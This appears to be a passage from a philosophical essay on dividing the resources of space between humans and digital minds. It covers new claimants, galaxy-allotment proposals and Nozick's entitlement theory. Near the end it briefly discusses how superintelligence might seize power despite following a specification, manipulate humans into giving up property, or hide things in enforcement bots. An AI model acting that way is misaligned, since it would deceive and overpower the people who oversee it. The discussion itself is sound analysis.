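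A right-libertarian can still object that the payment is too large, since Nozick's proviso would require far less for humans who could never have reached the star. Vallentyne's objection to rewarding the first claimant's luck answers this persuasively for the value that comes from the star's light and mass, but less so for the value that exists only because of what the digital minds invented. A single market price would combine the two, so an assessor would have to decide how much of it the claimants should share.

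## New claimants are created after the division

Suppose ten holders have divided 1,000 units of resources equally, so each has 100. One of them then creates 90 digital minds, each of which counts here as a separate claimant, even if all 90 began as copies of one program. There are now 100 claimants to the same 1,000 units, and the holders have to decide who gives up resources for the newcomers.

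If the 90 minds had arisen naturally, Steiner and Vallentyne would lower everyone's fair share from 100 units to 10. They treat this case differently because one of the holders chose to create the newcomers. Most arguments about such choices come from a debate over who should pay for children in a society that starts from fair shares. Olsaretti's *Egalitarian Justice, Population Size and Parents' Responsibility for the Costs of Children* distinguishes the cost of care from the cost of an added member. The cost of care is the time and money it takes to bring up a child. The cost of an added member is what others must give up once there is another adult with a claim to a fair share. A digital mind that starts up fully formed needs hardly any upbringing, so nearly all of its cost to others is the cost of an added member.

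### What each rule gives

The table compares five rules. The guaranteed minimum is set at 5 units for illustration.

| Rule | Each of the nine others | Creator | Each new mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide again among everyone | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Only the creator pays | 100 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| The creator pays first and the nine cover the rest | 10.1 | 0 | 10.1 |
| Guaranteed minimum of 5 units | 60.6 | 5 | 5 |
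| Single headcount at the start | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Dividing again leaves the creator and each of the nine with 90 fewer units, but the creator and the new minds together hold 910 units, where the creator alone held 100. If the minds share the creator's aims, which their designer may be able to arrange, 810 units have moved from the nine to the creator's side. The nine can recover them by each creating 90 minds of their own. There would then be 910 claimants with about 1.1 units each, and each original claimant and its 90 minds would together hold the 100 units that the claimant started with.

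Shulman and Bostrom describe a similar dilution of a universal basic income. If digital minds multiply quickly and have as strong a claim to the income as humans do, an equal payment has to fall below what a human needs to live on, towards the much smaller amount that keeps a digital mind running. Suppose a human needs 1 unit to survive. Dividing the 1,000 units again would then starve the human holders once there were more than 990 newcomers. Aiming for equal benefits instead of equal payments would not help the humans either, because most of the money would go to the minds that cost least to keep alive.

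When only the creator pays, the creator's 100 units are all there is for 91 claimants, which comes to about 1.1 each. A guaranteed minimum can produce anything between this result and a new division. If the minimum is *g* units and the creator pays first, the nine lose nothing until *g* exceeds 1.1. Above that, each of them keeps

*(1,000 − 91g)/9*

units. With a minimum of 5 they keep 60.6, and with a minimum of 10 they keep 10, exactly as if everyone had divided the resources again.

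### Why creators should pay

In *Equal Justice* (1991), the American philosopher Eric Rakowski gave the best-known argument for making people who create new claimants bear the cost. *Fairness, Costs, and Procreative Justice* (Elford, 2023) quotes his remark that "babies are not brought by storks whose whims are beyond our control". Rakowski argues that particular people decide to have them or carelessly end up with them, and he asks what right two people have to make everyone else settle for less than a fair share after a just division.

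Paula Casal and Andrew Williams reached a similar conclusion in *Equality of Resources and Procreative Justice* (2004). They hold that what children receive should ideally come only from their parents' share. They start from Dworkin's auction, in which the price of a bundle reflects what other people give up for one person to have it. On this view, people should choose how to live, including whether to have a child, knowing what others give up as a result. Casal and Williams make an allowance for children who benefit other people as well as burden them.

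Tomlin (2015), in *Should Kids Pay Their Own Way?*, illustrates the argument with a couple who breed two animals to get a pet. The couple couldn't reasonably send their neighbours the vet's bills. Tomlin also gives the main opposing argument, that everyone benefits from the next generation, so people who leave the whole cost to parents are free-riding. This argument could apply to digital minds that did useful work for the nine. But nobody can make more stars, and the nine would have to gain a great deal from that work to make up for losing 90 units each.

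Steiner and Vallentyne illustrate the argument with numbers. Two people divide 60 units equally. If one of them uses up 20, he can't then demand half of the remaining 40, because only the initial shares have to be equal. Suppose he instead creates another adult. The other original holder still has a right to 30 units, and the newcomer, like anyone else, also has a right to 30, so the creator must hand over all 30 of his units.

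Olsaretti extends the example by another generation. If everyone contributes to the newcomers' shares, each person's share falls from 30 units to 20 when the child arrives and to 15 when the grandchild does. If only creators must provide for newcomers, the holder with no children keeps 30 throughout, while the other 30 pass from parent to child to grandchild. No share has to be divided further as long as each creator makes only one newcomer. But a creator with 100 units who makes 90 newcomers cannot provide for them all, because by Steiner and Vallentyne's reasoning each has a right to 100 units, or 9,000 in all.

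Vallentyne (2002), in *Equality and the Duties of Procreators*, uses a case of this kind of mass creation to argue that creators must bear the cost that their offspring's claims impose on others. He imagines that people could clone millions of others, all with lives barely worth living, and had no duty to cover the cost. The newcomers would have the same claims to equality as everyone else, so the transfers to them would impoverish everybody. Vallentyne finds it grossly implausible that anyone may create people on these terms. He wrote about human parents, but he thinks the issues are basically the same for any created being with moral standing.

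Vallentyne holds that creators owe this duty to the other holders, and that their only special duty to their offspring is to give them a prospect of a life worth living. He rejects a duty to provide the best life the creator can afford, because children of rich parents would then have more valuable rights than children of poor ones. A creator who makes 90 contented minds and cannot endow them has therefore wronged the nine other holders. The new minds still have a claim to equality, but against everyone, not just their creator.

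### Whether fairness requires it

Elford argues that a commitment to fairness doesn't by itself require the people who create new claimants to bear the resulting loss. Someone can become worse off than before without becoming worse off than others, as when one villager drains the well that the whole village uses. Dividing the resources again is similar, since it leaves each of the ten original holders with 10 units.

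Those who think creators should bear the loss can reply that the nine lost their units through bad luck, while the creator lost them by choice. Elford answers that such a difference in luck need not be unfair. If two people have ten units each and one gives five to the other, the recipient has had good luck that the giver has not, but the giver could have kept the five units. Likewise, if each of the nine had an equal opportunity to create minds and share the loss with everybody else, those who chose not to can't call the result unfair. Those who want creators to bear the loss therefore need a separate argument for the principle that people should bear the losses they impose.

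Elford is right that the two ideas are distinct, but his argument assumes that everyone has an equal opportunity to create new claimants, which humans and digital minds would not have. A human couple needs nine months to have a baby and many years to raise it, whereas a digital mind with enough hardware could make 90 copies of itself in an afternoon. A human who loses 90 units to the copies had no comparable chance to impose the same loss in return. So in a mixed population, fairness in Elford's sense does count against sharing the loss equally.

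Olsaretti rejects several justifications for charging parents the full cost in *Children as negative externalities?*. As Elford reports, she objects that Rakowski assumes what he needs to prove. He says other people would have to accept less than their fair shares, but the dispute is about whether a fair share stays the same size when more people exist. If each person is entitled to an equal share of the resources, however many people there are, the nine lose nothing that was theirs when their holdings fall to 10 units.

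Steiner and Vallentyne's example of the person who used up 20 units partly answers this objection, since it shows why a holder can't reduce the shares of others by spending his own. But it doesn't show that creating a person is like spending, because a new person, unlike used-up resources, has a claim. The case for treating the two alike rests more on the consequences of repeated division, which would let those who create the most people shrink the shares of holders who create none.

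Creators might also have to provide for the minds that their own creations make. If each of the 90 made 90 more, there would be another 8,100 claimants. Olsaretti and Trifan (2025), in *My Child, Whose Emissions?*, discuss a similar problem in climate ethics, where some philosophers count a child's carbon emissions as part of the parents' own. They find it odd to count the emissions of one's great-grandchildren as one's own. They deny that having a child puts parents over their own carbon budget, at least for a certain number of children and some of the costs. But parents may still have weighty reasons not to have a child if other people are emitting too much. Similarly, a holder could be free to create one or two minds without being responsible for everything those minds later do, and still do wrong by creating 90 when resources are already stretched.

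### What the new minds can object to

If only the creator has to give up resources, a new mind gets 1.1 units while each of the nine keeps 100, about 91 times as much. The new mind can object that it did not choose its creator, the creator's wealth or the number of other minds created alongside it. Rakowski objects to making people give up resources because of a decision they didn't make, but the new minds didn't make it either, and nearly all of the shortfall falls on them.

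Steiner and Vallentyne accept this objection. They hold that being created by somebody does not reduce a person's right to an equal share, so if the creator is dead, is too poor or can't be made to provide that share for some other reason, everyone else must provide it. They don't say how to divide resources when there aren't enough to satisfy every claim. If the creator gives up all 100 units and the other 99 claimants share equally, each gets 1,000/99, or about 10.1. For the nine, this is barely better than dividing again, and the main difference is that the creator ends up with nothing.

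Someone who wants only creators to give up resources for the people they create can reply that nobody should have made the 90 minds. As Olsaretti explains, the rule is supposed to guide people before they create anyone, and those who can't provide fair shares would have to refrain. The shares of 1.1 units then result from breaking the rule. This is a good reply to a complaint from the creator, but it doesn't answer a complaint from the 90 minds, because they did not break the rule.

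Tomlin suggests that children might, once they grow up, pay part of the cost of raising them, because they benefited from it. He does not apply this to the cost of added members, which he treats separately. A digital mind might likewise repay the cost of its early training out of later earnings, but it could not provide its own starting share this way, because it is supposed to have that share from the start.

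### When the creator has nothing left

A creator who still has all 100 units can provide only a small part of what the new minds are due. Suppose instead that the creator used all 100 units to build them, leaving only the 900 units held by the other nine.

| Rule | Each of the nine others | Creator | Each new mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide again among everyone | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Only the creator pays | 100 | 0 | 0 |
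| The creator pays first and the nine cover the rest | 9.1 | 0 | 9.1 |
| Guaranteed minimum of 5 units | 49.4 | 5 | 5 |
| Single headcount at the start | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the resources again now rewards the creator for spending everything, which Steiner and Vallentyne's argument about initial shares rules out. Making only the creator provide for the new minds leaves them with nothing, and they will stop running unless somebody gives them electricity. Guaranteeing a minimum protects them but takes about 51 units from each of the nine. Part of that loss comes from including the creator in the guarantee. If the creator were excluded, each of the nine would keep 50 units.

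The guaranteed minimum seems the most defensible of these results if the 90 minds already exist. Neither the nine nor the new minds have done anything wrong, and losing half of a large holding is easier to bear than having nothing. But under this guarantee, future creators can expect other people to look after whatever they make. The guarantee also can't be met for more than 180 claimants, since there are only 900 units and each claimant is owed 5.

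### Counting only once

A single headcount removes the incentive to create minds to gain their shares. According to the Foresight Institute's summary of talks by David Friedman and James Bennett on property in space, Bennett thought paying everyone a basic income from public natural resources seemed a good system, and said it works in Alaska. But he warned that the headcount for the initial dividend would have to be instantaneous, or people would adopt "exploitative breeding or migration strategies" to collect more of it.

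The need for an instantaneous count is much greater with digital minds. If the holders announced a count for noon tomorrow, anyone with spare hardware could spend the night making copies. Bennett also criticised an international conference for giving each country a slot when it divided up radio frequencies, which left small countries with large amounts of bandwidth that they could sell. The example shows that someone must decide which units count as equals before counting them.

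A surprise count would protect the ten holders, but it would leave every later mind without a claim, even those that nobody created to gain a larger share. Conditional titles were meant to avoid this unfairness to latecomers. A better way to heed Bennett's warning is to stop creators from profiting by creating claimants, while still accepting that the claimants themselves may have rights.

### Bonds and quotas

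Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor. Governments would probably limit how fast people could reproduce, because otherwise a few irresponsible parents could bankrupt any welfare system. Prospective parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet their children's needs, or apply for permits issued under a quota. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if such limits would be acceptable for these humans, similar limits may be acceptable for digital minds.

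The bond has a precedent in *On Liberty* (1859), where John Stuart Mill defended laws that forbade couples to marry unless they could show they had the means to support a family. The bond's effect depends on how much it must provide for each new mind. If each mind needs 0.1 units to run and the bond provides only for that need, the creator could make all 90 by setting aside 9 units. With a bond of 5 units per mind, the creator could make 19 and keep 5 units. If every newcomer must receive a full share of 100, the creator could make only one and would have nothing left. Shulman and Bostrom speak only of needs, so their bond would keep newcomers from becoming destitute, but it would not protect the nine if newcomers also had a claim to equal shares.

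A creator could also earn the money for a larger bond. The legal philosopher Bruce Ackerman, whom Olsaretti quotes, imagines a million people on a spaceship with a million grains of a valuable substance called manna. They may have two million children if they first invest the manna so that it yields at least two million grains by the time the children grow up. A creator could similarly build enough computers and power stations to endow new minds without taking anything from the other holders.

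A quota limits the number of newcomers but doesn't determine who provides for them. If each of the ten holders could create one mind, there would be at most 20 claimants, so holders could plan on having at least 50 units each after another division. If they could also sell their permits, someone who wanted to create several minds would have to buy permits from other holders, who would then create none.

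Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copied themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. The creator and the 90 minds would then have one vote between them instead of 91 of the 100 votes. Splitting a vote this way is easier to justify than giving each of them 1.1 units, because a mind with a very small vote can still live well. But over time it could leave most of the population with almost no say in how much they receive.

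A bond also makes it harder for the poor to create anyone. Vallentyne's own view faces a similar worry. He replies that people who started with fair prospects and became poor through their own choices have no complaint, but that those who started with less are entitled to compensation, which should reflect how much harder it is for them to have children. New minds that start with 1.1 units have clearly started with less. If their creator can't compensate them, the nine would have to, so charging only the creator would not protect the nine for long.

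## Proposals to allot galaxies to people now living

Bostrom and Shulman suggest giving everyone now alive a minimum share of other galaxies. In a scenario that a group of AI forecasters published in July 2026, people would receive claims to galaxies, which they could then sell. Under either proposal, humans would settle their own shares before most digital minds exist.

### Two million stars each

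Bostrom and Shulman think all of humanity should share in the gains if the development of AI goes well. They tentatively propose three minimum levels, and find the case for each plausible but weaker than the one before. First, everybody should have access to at least a fantastically good life, with the option of developing into something more than human. Second, everybody should have at least one quadrillionth (10⁻¹⁵) of the resources in the accessible universe, assuming that no extraterrestrials have a claim to them. Third, existing humanity should control a significant fraction of those resources, such as 10 per cent, broadly distributed.

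The table converts these fractions to numbers of stars, assuming that the 20 billion accessible galaxies hold 100 billion stars each (2 × 10²¹ in all, near the bottom of Ord's range) and that 8.2 billion people divide humanity's part equally. It includes the split that Shulman and Bostrom proposed earlier, in which humans get 0.01 per cent and super-beneficiaries get the rest.

| Humanity's part of the whole | Stars for each person | Value to humans, compared with having everything |
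|---|---|---|
| 0.00082% (one quadrillionth each) | 2 million | 85% |
| 0.01% | 24 million | 88% |
| 10% | 24 billion | 97% |
| 100% | 240 billion | 100% |

If there are really 10²³ stars, each person gets 50 times as many.

The last column is a check on the suggestion that 0.01 per cent may be more than 90 per cent as good for humans as having everything. It is based on the assumption that each tenfold increase in power is worth the same to them, starting from what humanity uses now. The sun puts out about 2 × 10¹³ times as much power as humanity uses, so 2 × 10²¹ similar stars would put out 4 × 10³⁴ times as much, which is 34.6 tenfold increases. People who accept 0.01 per cent give up four of these and keep 30.6, or 88 per cent. The suggestion is about right if people value resources in this way. If they valued resources in proportion to the amount, 0.01 per cent would be worth only 0.01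 per cent as much as everything.

The quadrillionth is a very low minimum share. Together, the shares of all 8.2 billion people come to less than a hundred-thousandth of the whole, so one company could own everything else without violating the minimum. Only the suggestion of 10 per cent with a broad distribution would rule that out, and 10 per cent is about 12,000 times the combined minimum shares.

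The size of each share also depends on who belongs to humanity. Bostrom and Shulman think past generations should possibly count as equal beneficiaries, since carrying out the wishes of the dead or promoting their values might still benefit them. Demographers estimate that about 117 billion people have ever been born. Dividing the 10 per cent among all of them would reduce each share from 24 billion stars to 1.7 billion. Bostrom and Shulman are more confident that the dead deserve some consideration, such as more than 1 per cent of humanity's allocation, which would hardly affect the living. Steiner and Vallentyne would give the dead nothing because they deny that the dead have rights.

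A utilitarian could ask why humans should get even 0.01 per cent when super-beneficiaries would gain more from it. Shulman and Bostrom defend the human share as a practical compromise, whether or not the best moral theory would support it. The compromise hedges against moral error, respects people who hold different views, and gives both sides less reason to fight. They compare it to the common view that societies may protect minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. The comparison works fairly well for 0.01 per cent, which would take almost nothing from the majority, but less well for 10 per cent, since few people think a minority is entitled to a tenth of everything merely because it was there first.

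A compromise could also take distance into account. Utilitarians who weigh all lives equally, regardless of place or time, have no reason to prefer nearby stars or quick results. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the utilitarians' influence might therefore mostly affect distant galaxies in the distant future. In exchange, humans who want something they can use soon could take more of the nearby stars.

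### Tickets to other galaxies

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) is a scenario meant to recommend a course of action rather than predict one. *AI 2040 Plan A Thread* lists six authors, including Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, the United States and China regulate AI jointly and delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. The plan for space is in an epilogue and a Space Governance Supplement. Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the authors put it there because they worried policymakers in Washington would find a discussion of galaxy auctions too strange.

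In *AI 2040 Plan A*, a discussion on the AI safety website Alignment Forum, commenters describe tickets that everyone would receive and could sell. One commenter values each ticket at about a ten-billionth of the accessible universe, which is 200 billion stars, or two galaxies. If all 8.2 billion people received one, humans would own 82 per cent of the accessible universe, about eight times the minimum share that Bostrom and Shulman suggest.

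According to a critical essay, *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality*, the supplement considers making people wait before they may sell. It also raises the possibility of distributing 10 per cent of resources now, 10 per cent in a century, 10 per cent in a millennium, and so on. The essay also reports that the epilogue includes a plan to give 10 per cent of resources to people who have behaved altruistically.

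These discussions mention no share for digital minds. The protections they describe are rules against slavery and torture, which could cover digital minds as well as humans. One commenter in *AI 2040 Plan A* notes that, according to the supplement, advanced AI might have to reflect at some length to work out exactly what the rules forbid, for instance by deciding which experiences are bad for a mind. One of the plan's authors replied that in practice humans should hand most such questions to AI systems that are good at philosophy, but conceded that these may be very difficult to build.

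Even with clear rules, a digital mind could be badly off. One commenter imagines ticket-holders who want new forms of life to worship them. An owner could fill a galaxy with such worshippers, who would own nothing, without enslaving or torturing any of them. Another commenter suggests giving inhabitants a right to leave. But if every galaxy has an owner, anyone who leaves needs another owner's permission to enter a different galaxy, which is the kind of dependence that van der Vossen's proviso forbids.

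The same discussion covers owners who order their AI systems to keep them faithful to a religion forever. A defender of the plan answers that people used to fight wars over religion, and that agreeing to live and let live has worked better than most alternatives. That is a good reason for owners to tolerate one another, but such tolerance does much less to protect the minds an owner creates, because they had no part in the allotment.

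### Selling a galaxy

*Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* objects that equal tickets need not stay equal, because people who are rich when advanced AI arrives could buy other people's galaxies and would then stay ahead for as long as property lasts. The epilogue it criticizes presents a permanent underclass, rich by the standards of 2026, as a tolerable part of a very good future. The essay agrees that this future would be better than most, but argues that no one should treat the underclass as acceptable.

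The differences could become very large. Suppose buyers spent 500 trillion dollars, roughly the world's present wealth, on all 20 billion galaxies. The average galaxy would cost 25,000 dollars, a ticket would sell for 50,000 dollars, and someone with 100 billion dollars could buy four million galaxies.

One commenter in *AI 2040 Plan A* doubts that there is enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell their tickets. But if even 5 per cent of people sold to a few buyers, those buyers would own 820 million galaxies.

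*Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* argues that people with two galaxies each could still have reason to complain if their neighbours owned far more. A second mansion adds little to a life, but a mind could use extra energy to keep running longer, and its lifespan would grow almost in proportion to its resources. Someone with one galaxy would therefore live about a thousandth as long as someone with a thousand.

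This argument also counts against Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, which is attractive to humans only if each additional unit of resources is worth less to them than the one before. People who want to live as long as physics allows would find 0.01 per cent of the universe a poor substitute for all of it. But the last billion years of a life are probably worth less to someone than the first thousand, in which case the inequality also matters less.

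The essay compares the tickets to the vouchers that Russians received after the Soviet Union collapsed. Ordinary people largely sold their shares in state companies cheaply, and within a decade a few owners had control. The comparison is imperfect because Russians who sold their vouchers often needed the money, while people under Plan A would have a large income. Astral Codex Ten describes the plan's citizen's dividend as starting at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaching $1.6 million a year by 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. Recipients wouldn't need to sell a galaxy to cover basic needs, but they might still sell it for far too little because nobody knows what a galaxy will be worth. A waiting period would reduce this risk.

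Others doubt that the inequality would last. LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) notes that Karl Marx saw real problems in early industrial society, such as falling wages and the concentration of capital, but wrongly concluded that it had to be completely replaced. Wages are far higher now than in his time and inequality is lower, which LawAI credits to liberal institutions, including property rights, freedom of contract and democratic government. One difficulty with the analogy is that workers could strike for higher pay because factory owners needed them, while a galaxy's owner with capable machines may not need any workers.

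*Dos Capital* lists the conditions needed for inequality to grow without limit. Machines must replace all human labour, and capital must keep earning high returns. Humans must still own most of the capital and invest it sensibly, even though other minds far outmatch them. Governments must redistribute little, and everyone must respect property claims of any size for ever. Each of these assumptions is open to doubt, but a plan to protect human property claims on this scale would make the last one more likely, so the plan's supporters can't rely on that assumption being false.

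The proposals could affect people's behaviour before anyone reaches a star. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* warns that if people expect to keep for ever whatever they hold when advanced AI arrives, they have a reason to take reckless bets and oppose safety measures that might delay their gains. The supplement acknowledges the danger of people jockeying for position. Giving everyone an equal ticket removes the reason to compete for galaxies directly, but if tickets can be bought, people have a new reason to race for money. The essay also argues that the reward for altruists is unlikely to help much, because people would learn to imitate whatever the judges counted as altruism.

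### Shares that nobody can sell

The essay's first remedy is to make the shares inalienable, so that people could not sell them, pledge them as collateral or lease them for a thousand years. American law already stops people from assigning their Social Security benefits to others, and many countries ban the sale of organs. The rule would prevent trades that both sides want. The essay answers this objection by noting that people also may not sell themselves into slavery, and that nearly everyone would find some use for a share, even if they only mined it and sent the output home.

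That last suggestion fails for seven-eighths of the accessible universe, the part more than halfway to its edge, because nothing sent back from there could ever reach Earth. Somebody who owned an inalienable galaxy there but stayed on Earth could only send others to use it. A rule that let people exchange distant galaxies for nearby ones, but not for money, would avoid some of this waste without letting the rich buy up galaxies.

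The second remedy is to leave most resources unallotted for now. The essay would distribute everything within 1,000 light years first, then successive shells, each 1,000 light years thick, through some future competition or civic process. People could correct mistakes between rounds. At the density of stars near the sun, about four per thousand cubic light years, the first sphere would contain 17 million stars, or one for every 480 people. More than 16 million rounds would come before the last shell.

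The supplement's schedule, which releases 10 per cent at a time, gives people much more at the start, about 20 billion stars each if they divided the first release equally. But if the intervals kept growing tenfold, the tenth release would come after ten billion years. By then the expansion of the universe would have put most of the galaxies that are now reachable out of reach of any craft that had not already left. So somebody would have to settle the later portions in advance and look after them for owners not yet chosen. Later rounds would also need a rule against creating copies of people to collect extra shares.

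Steiner's tax could be a third remedy that leaves people free to trade. People who had sold their tickets would still receive an equal share of the rent from every galaxy, and holding more galaxies would bring no unearned income. No fund could collect the tax over the largest distances, and *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* doubts that large-scale redistribution is politically feasible. Within the Milky Way, though, the tax seems better than forbidding sales.

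### The Wilt Chamberlain argument

Nozick gave the best-known defence of letting people make an equal distribution unequal through trade. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he asks readers to start with whatever distribution of wealth they think just, such as equal shares. The basketball player Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket to his team's home games. A million people come to watch him during the season, and he ends up with $250,000, much more than anyone else.

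Everyone in the crowd was entitled to the money and chose to spend it this way. People who stayed at home still have their shares. Nozick asks how the result could be unjust when the starting point was just. He concludes that nobody can preserve equal shares, or any other fixed pattern, without continually interfering in people's lives, by stopping them from giving things to one another or by taking the things back afterwards.

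The argument also applies to galaxies. Suppose everyone has a ticket for 200 billion stars, and a million people each pay a musician 100 million stars for a concert. The musician gains 10¹⁴ stars, or about a thousand galaxies. Each fan still has 199.9 billion stars and has heard the concert. If nobody cheated or threatened anyone, it is hard to identify a payment that was wrong.

Cohen replied to Nozick in 1977 that people who stay at home may still lose something, because what they can do with their shares depends on how much others have. Someone with far more than everyone else has power over them, and their children will be born into a society they never agreed to. This reply is much stronger for galaxies than for basketball tickets. Chamberlain's money would eventually pass to others or run out, but the musician could hold the thousand galaxies for billions of years, and most of the people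 and digital minds affected would come into existence after the concert.

Nozick also assumes that a just share includes the right to transfer it. Someone who receives only the use of a galaxy, like a life tenant in a house, has no title to sell. The Chamberlain argument therefore doesn't show that the designers of a plan must make tickets tradable, only that if they grant full ownership, they should expect shares to become unequal and will need to justify interfering later. The comparison with slavery would not have persuaded Nozick, who thought that a free society would let people sell themselves.

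His own theory still limits what a rich buyer may do. As with the water hole, nobody may buy up every galaxy and leave others worse off than they would have been under common use. A buyer also needs just title to both the money and the galaxy. Under his principle of rectification, if part of a fortune comes from past theft or conquest, the victims keep their claims even after the owner exchanges it for stars. Few owners of large fortunes could prove that every past transfer was just.

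### Whether the titles would last

These disputes all assume that somebody would respect claims to galaxies. Simon Lermen argues in *On Owning Galaxies* (2026) that human property would not survive the arrival of superintelligence. Property rights are entries in government databases, and they last only while somebody has the power to enforce them. The Aztecs were rich but had weaker arms than the Spanish, who took their gold. A superintelligence would be far stronger than any government, and could either keep the universe or give it to humans, who might later replace the superintelligence.

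Lermen also considers a future with many AI systems. They might respect one another's property because war would leave them worse off, but humans would not be parties to their agreements. Even a superintelligence that formally respected human titles could persuade people to sign them away, since humans would be hopelessly outmatched in any trade with it. A superintelligence that cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it appeared.

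Alexander replied in the comments that this is too quick. He agrees that if AI systems don't share human aims, nobody will get anything. But companies currently try to train them to follow a written specification, as a good remote worker follows instructions, and the specification will probably tell them to serve users and obey the law. If that training succeeds, people will ask the systems for advice, and today's economy may develop gradually into whatever comes next. Few people would have the time or the power to abolish money during such a rapid change, and many of the most powerful would want to keep it. He defends this as one of many possible futures.

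Alexander himself had raised some of the doubts earlier. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* suggests that AI might kill everyone, or that benevolent superintelligences might rule like gods and level out human inequalities.

Lermen answered that companies wrote these specifications for chatbots, and that a system can learn to follow a document in familiar situations and still not follow it when it could seize power. Another commenter granted that one executive might struggle to use a company's AI for private ends, but asked whether the company as a whole would find it as hard to turn the AI against everyone else. The exchange leaves Alexander with the claim that property may continue if people learn to make powerful AI follow instructions and if those who give the instructions want property to continue, and Lermen is right that neither condition is guaranteed.

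His point about persuasion matters for Plan A because tradable tickets would be the easiest kind of property to lose if cleverer minds can persuade humans to give up anything they are allowed to sell. This is a better argument for inalienable shares than the worry about rich humans, although a mind that could persuade everyone to sell might also persuade them to repeal the ban on selling.

Bostrom and Shulman see a further danger even if AI systems are not hostile. Wars, revolutions and expropriations have happened throughout history, and digital minds could go through them much faster. If a society has one upheaval per century of subjective time, and its members think a thousand times faster than humans, an upheaval will come about every five weeks. To keep a share for 80 years, a human would have to hold on to it through roughly 800 upheavals. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that humans would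 need extremely stable peace and economic protection.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest building treaty bots, AI systems designed to enforce an agreement permanently. Humans could design one and let more capable digital minds inspect it, which would reduce the risk that the digital minds had hidden something in it. This would work only if humans could build a capable enough bot. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to uphold the agreement, though they ask whether it is acceptable to engineer someone's preferences to secure consent. Either kind of enforcer would have to be present in each galaxy it protected because, as Forethought points out, an aggressor could conquer an occupied galaxy millions of years before its neighbours found out.

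If Lermen is right, the shares could still be just, because theft can be wrong even where no court can punish it. But it would then be foolish to accept a greater risk from AI in exchange for a galaxy that nobody can deliver.

### Testing the shares

On Locke's theory, a ticket to a galaxy does not by itself make anyone its owner, because nobody has worked on the galaxy. Rothbard would compare the ticket-holders to Crusoe claiming a continent. At most, the tickets are promises among humans about who may take what, and Kant would want everyone to help make them. According to Astral Codex Ten, most countries would join Plan A's agreement on AI as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". Agreements of that kind could not bind everyone, and certainly not digital minds that had no part in them.

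Under Nozick's weak proviso, living humans can hardly object to any of the proposals, since nobody uses other galaxies now. If digital minds existed when humans claimed 82 per cent of the universe under Plan A, they could object that they had lost the freedom to use it and might have reached it first, and the humans would owe them compensation. A share of one quadrillionth per human would leave digital minds almost everything, and even a total human share of 10 per cent would leave most galaxies unclaimed.

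Humans would have enough to satisfy a sufficiency proviso long before they owned any stars. The citizen's dividend alone would pay for most projects anyone now has, so the proviso gives humans no claim to a galaxy and no grounds to object if others own a million. A digital mind, however, may lack its own hardware and a reliable source of power even if nobody enslaves or tortures it. Plan A would have to guarantee these as well to satisfy the proviso. Bostrom and Shulman's shares leave ample resources for digital minds if whoever controls the rest makes those resources available.

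Plan A's tickets satisfy an equal-share proviso among living humans at first, but might stop doing so once people sell them. Neither the quadrillionth nor a broad distribution of 10 per cent guarantees equal shares. If digital minds count too, whether a share is equal depends on how many of them there are, because an equal share is one divided by the number of claimants.

| Share for each living human | Claimants at which it is an equal share |
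|---|---|
| A ten-billionth (Plan A's ticket) | 10 billion |
| An equal part of 10% | 82 billion |
| An equal part of 0.01% | 82 trillion |
| One quadrillionth | 1 quadrillion |

Plan A's ticket leaves room for only 1.8 billion digital minds with equal shares. A human share of 10 per cent leaves room for nine digital minds per human. Left-libertarians who measure equality by opportunity for welfare could defend larger human shares than these, but those who want shares of equal value could not. By the equal-value standard, even the one-quadrillionth share would eventually be too large, because a population that began with one digital mind would pass a quadrillion after 50 doublings.
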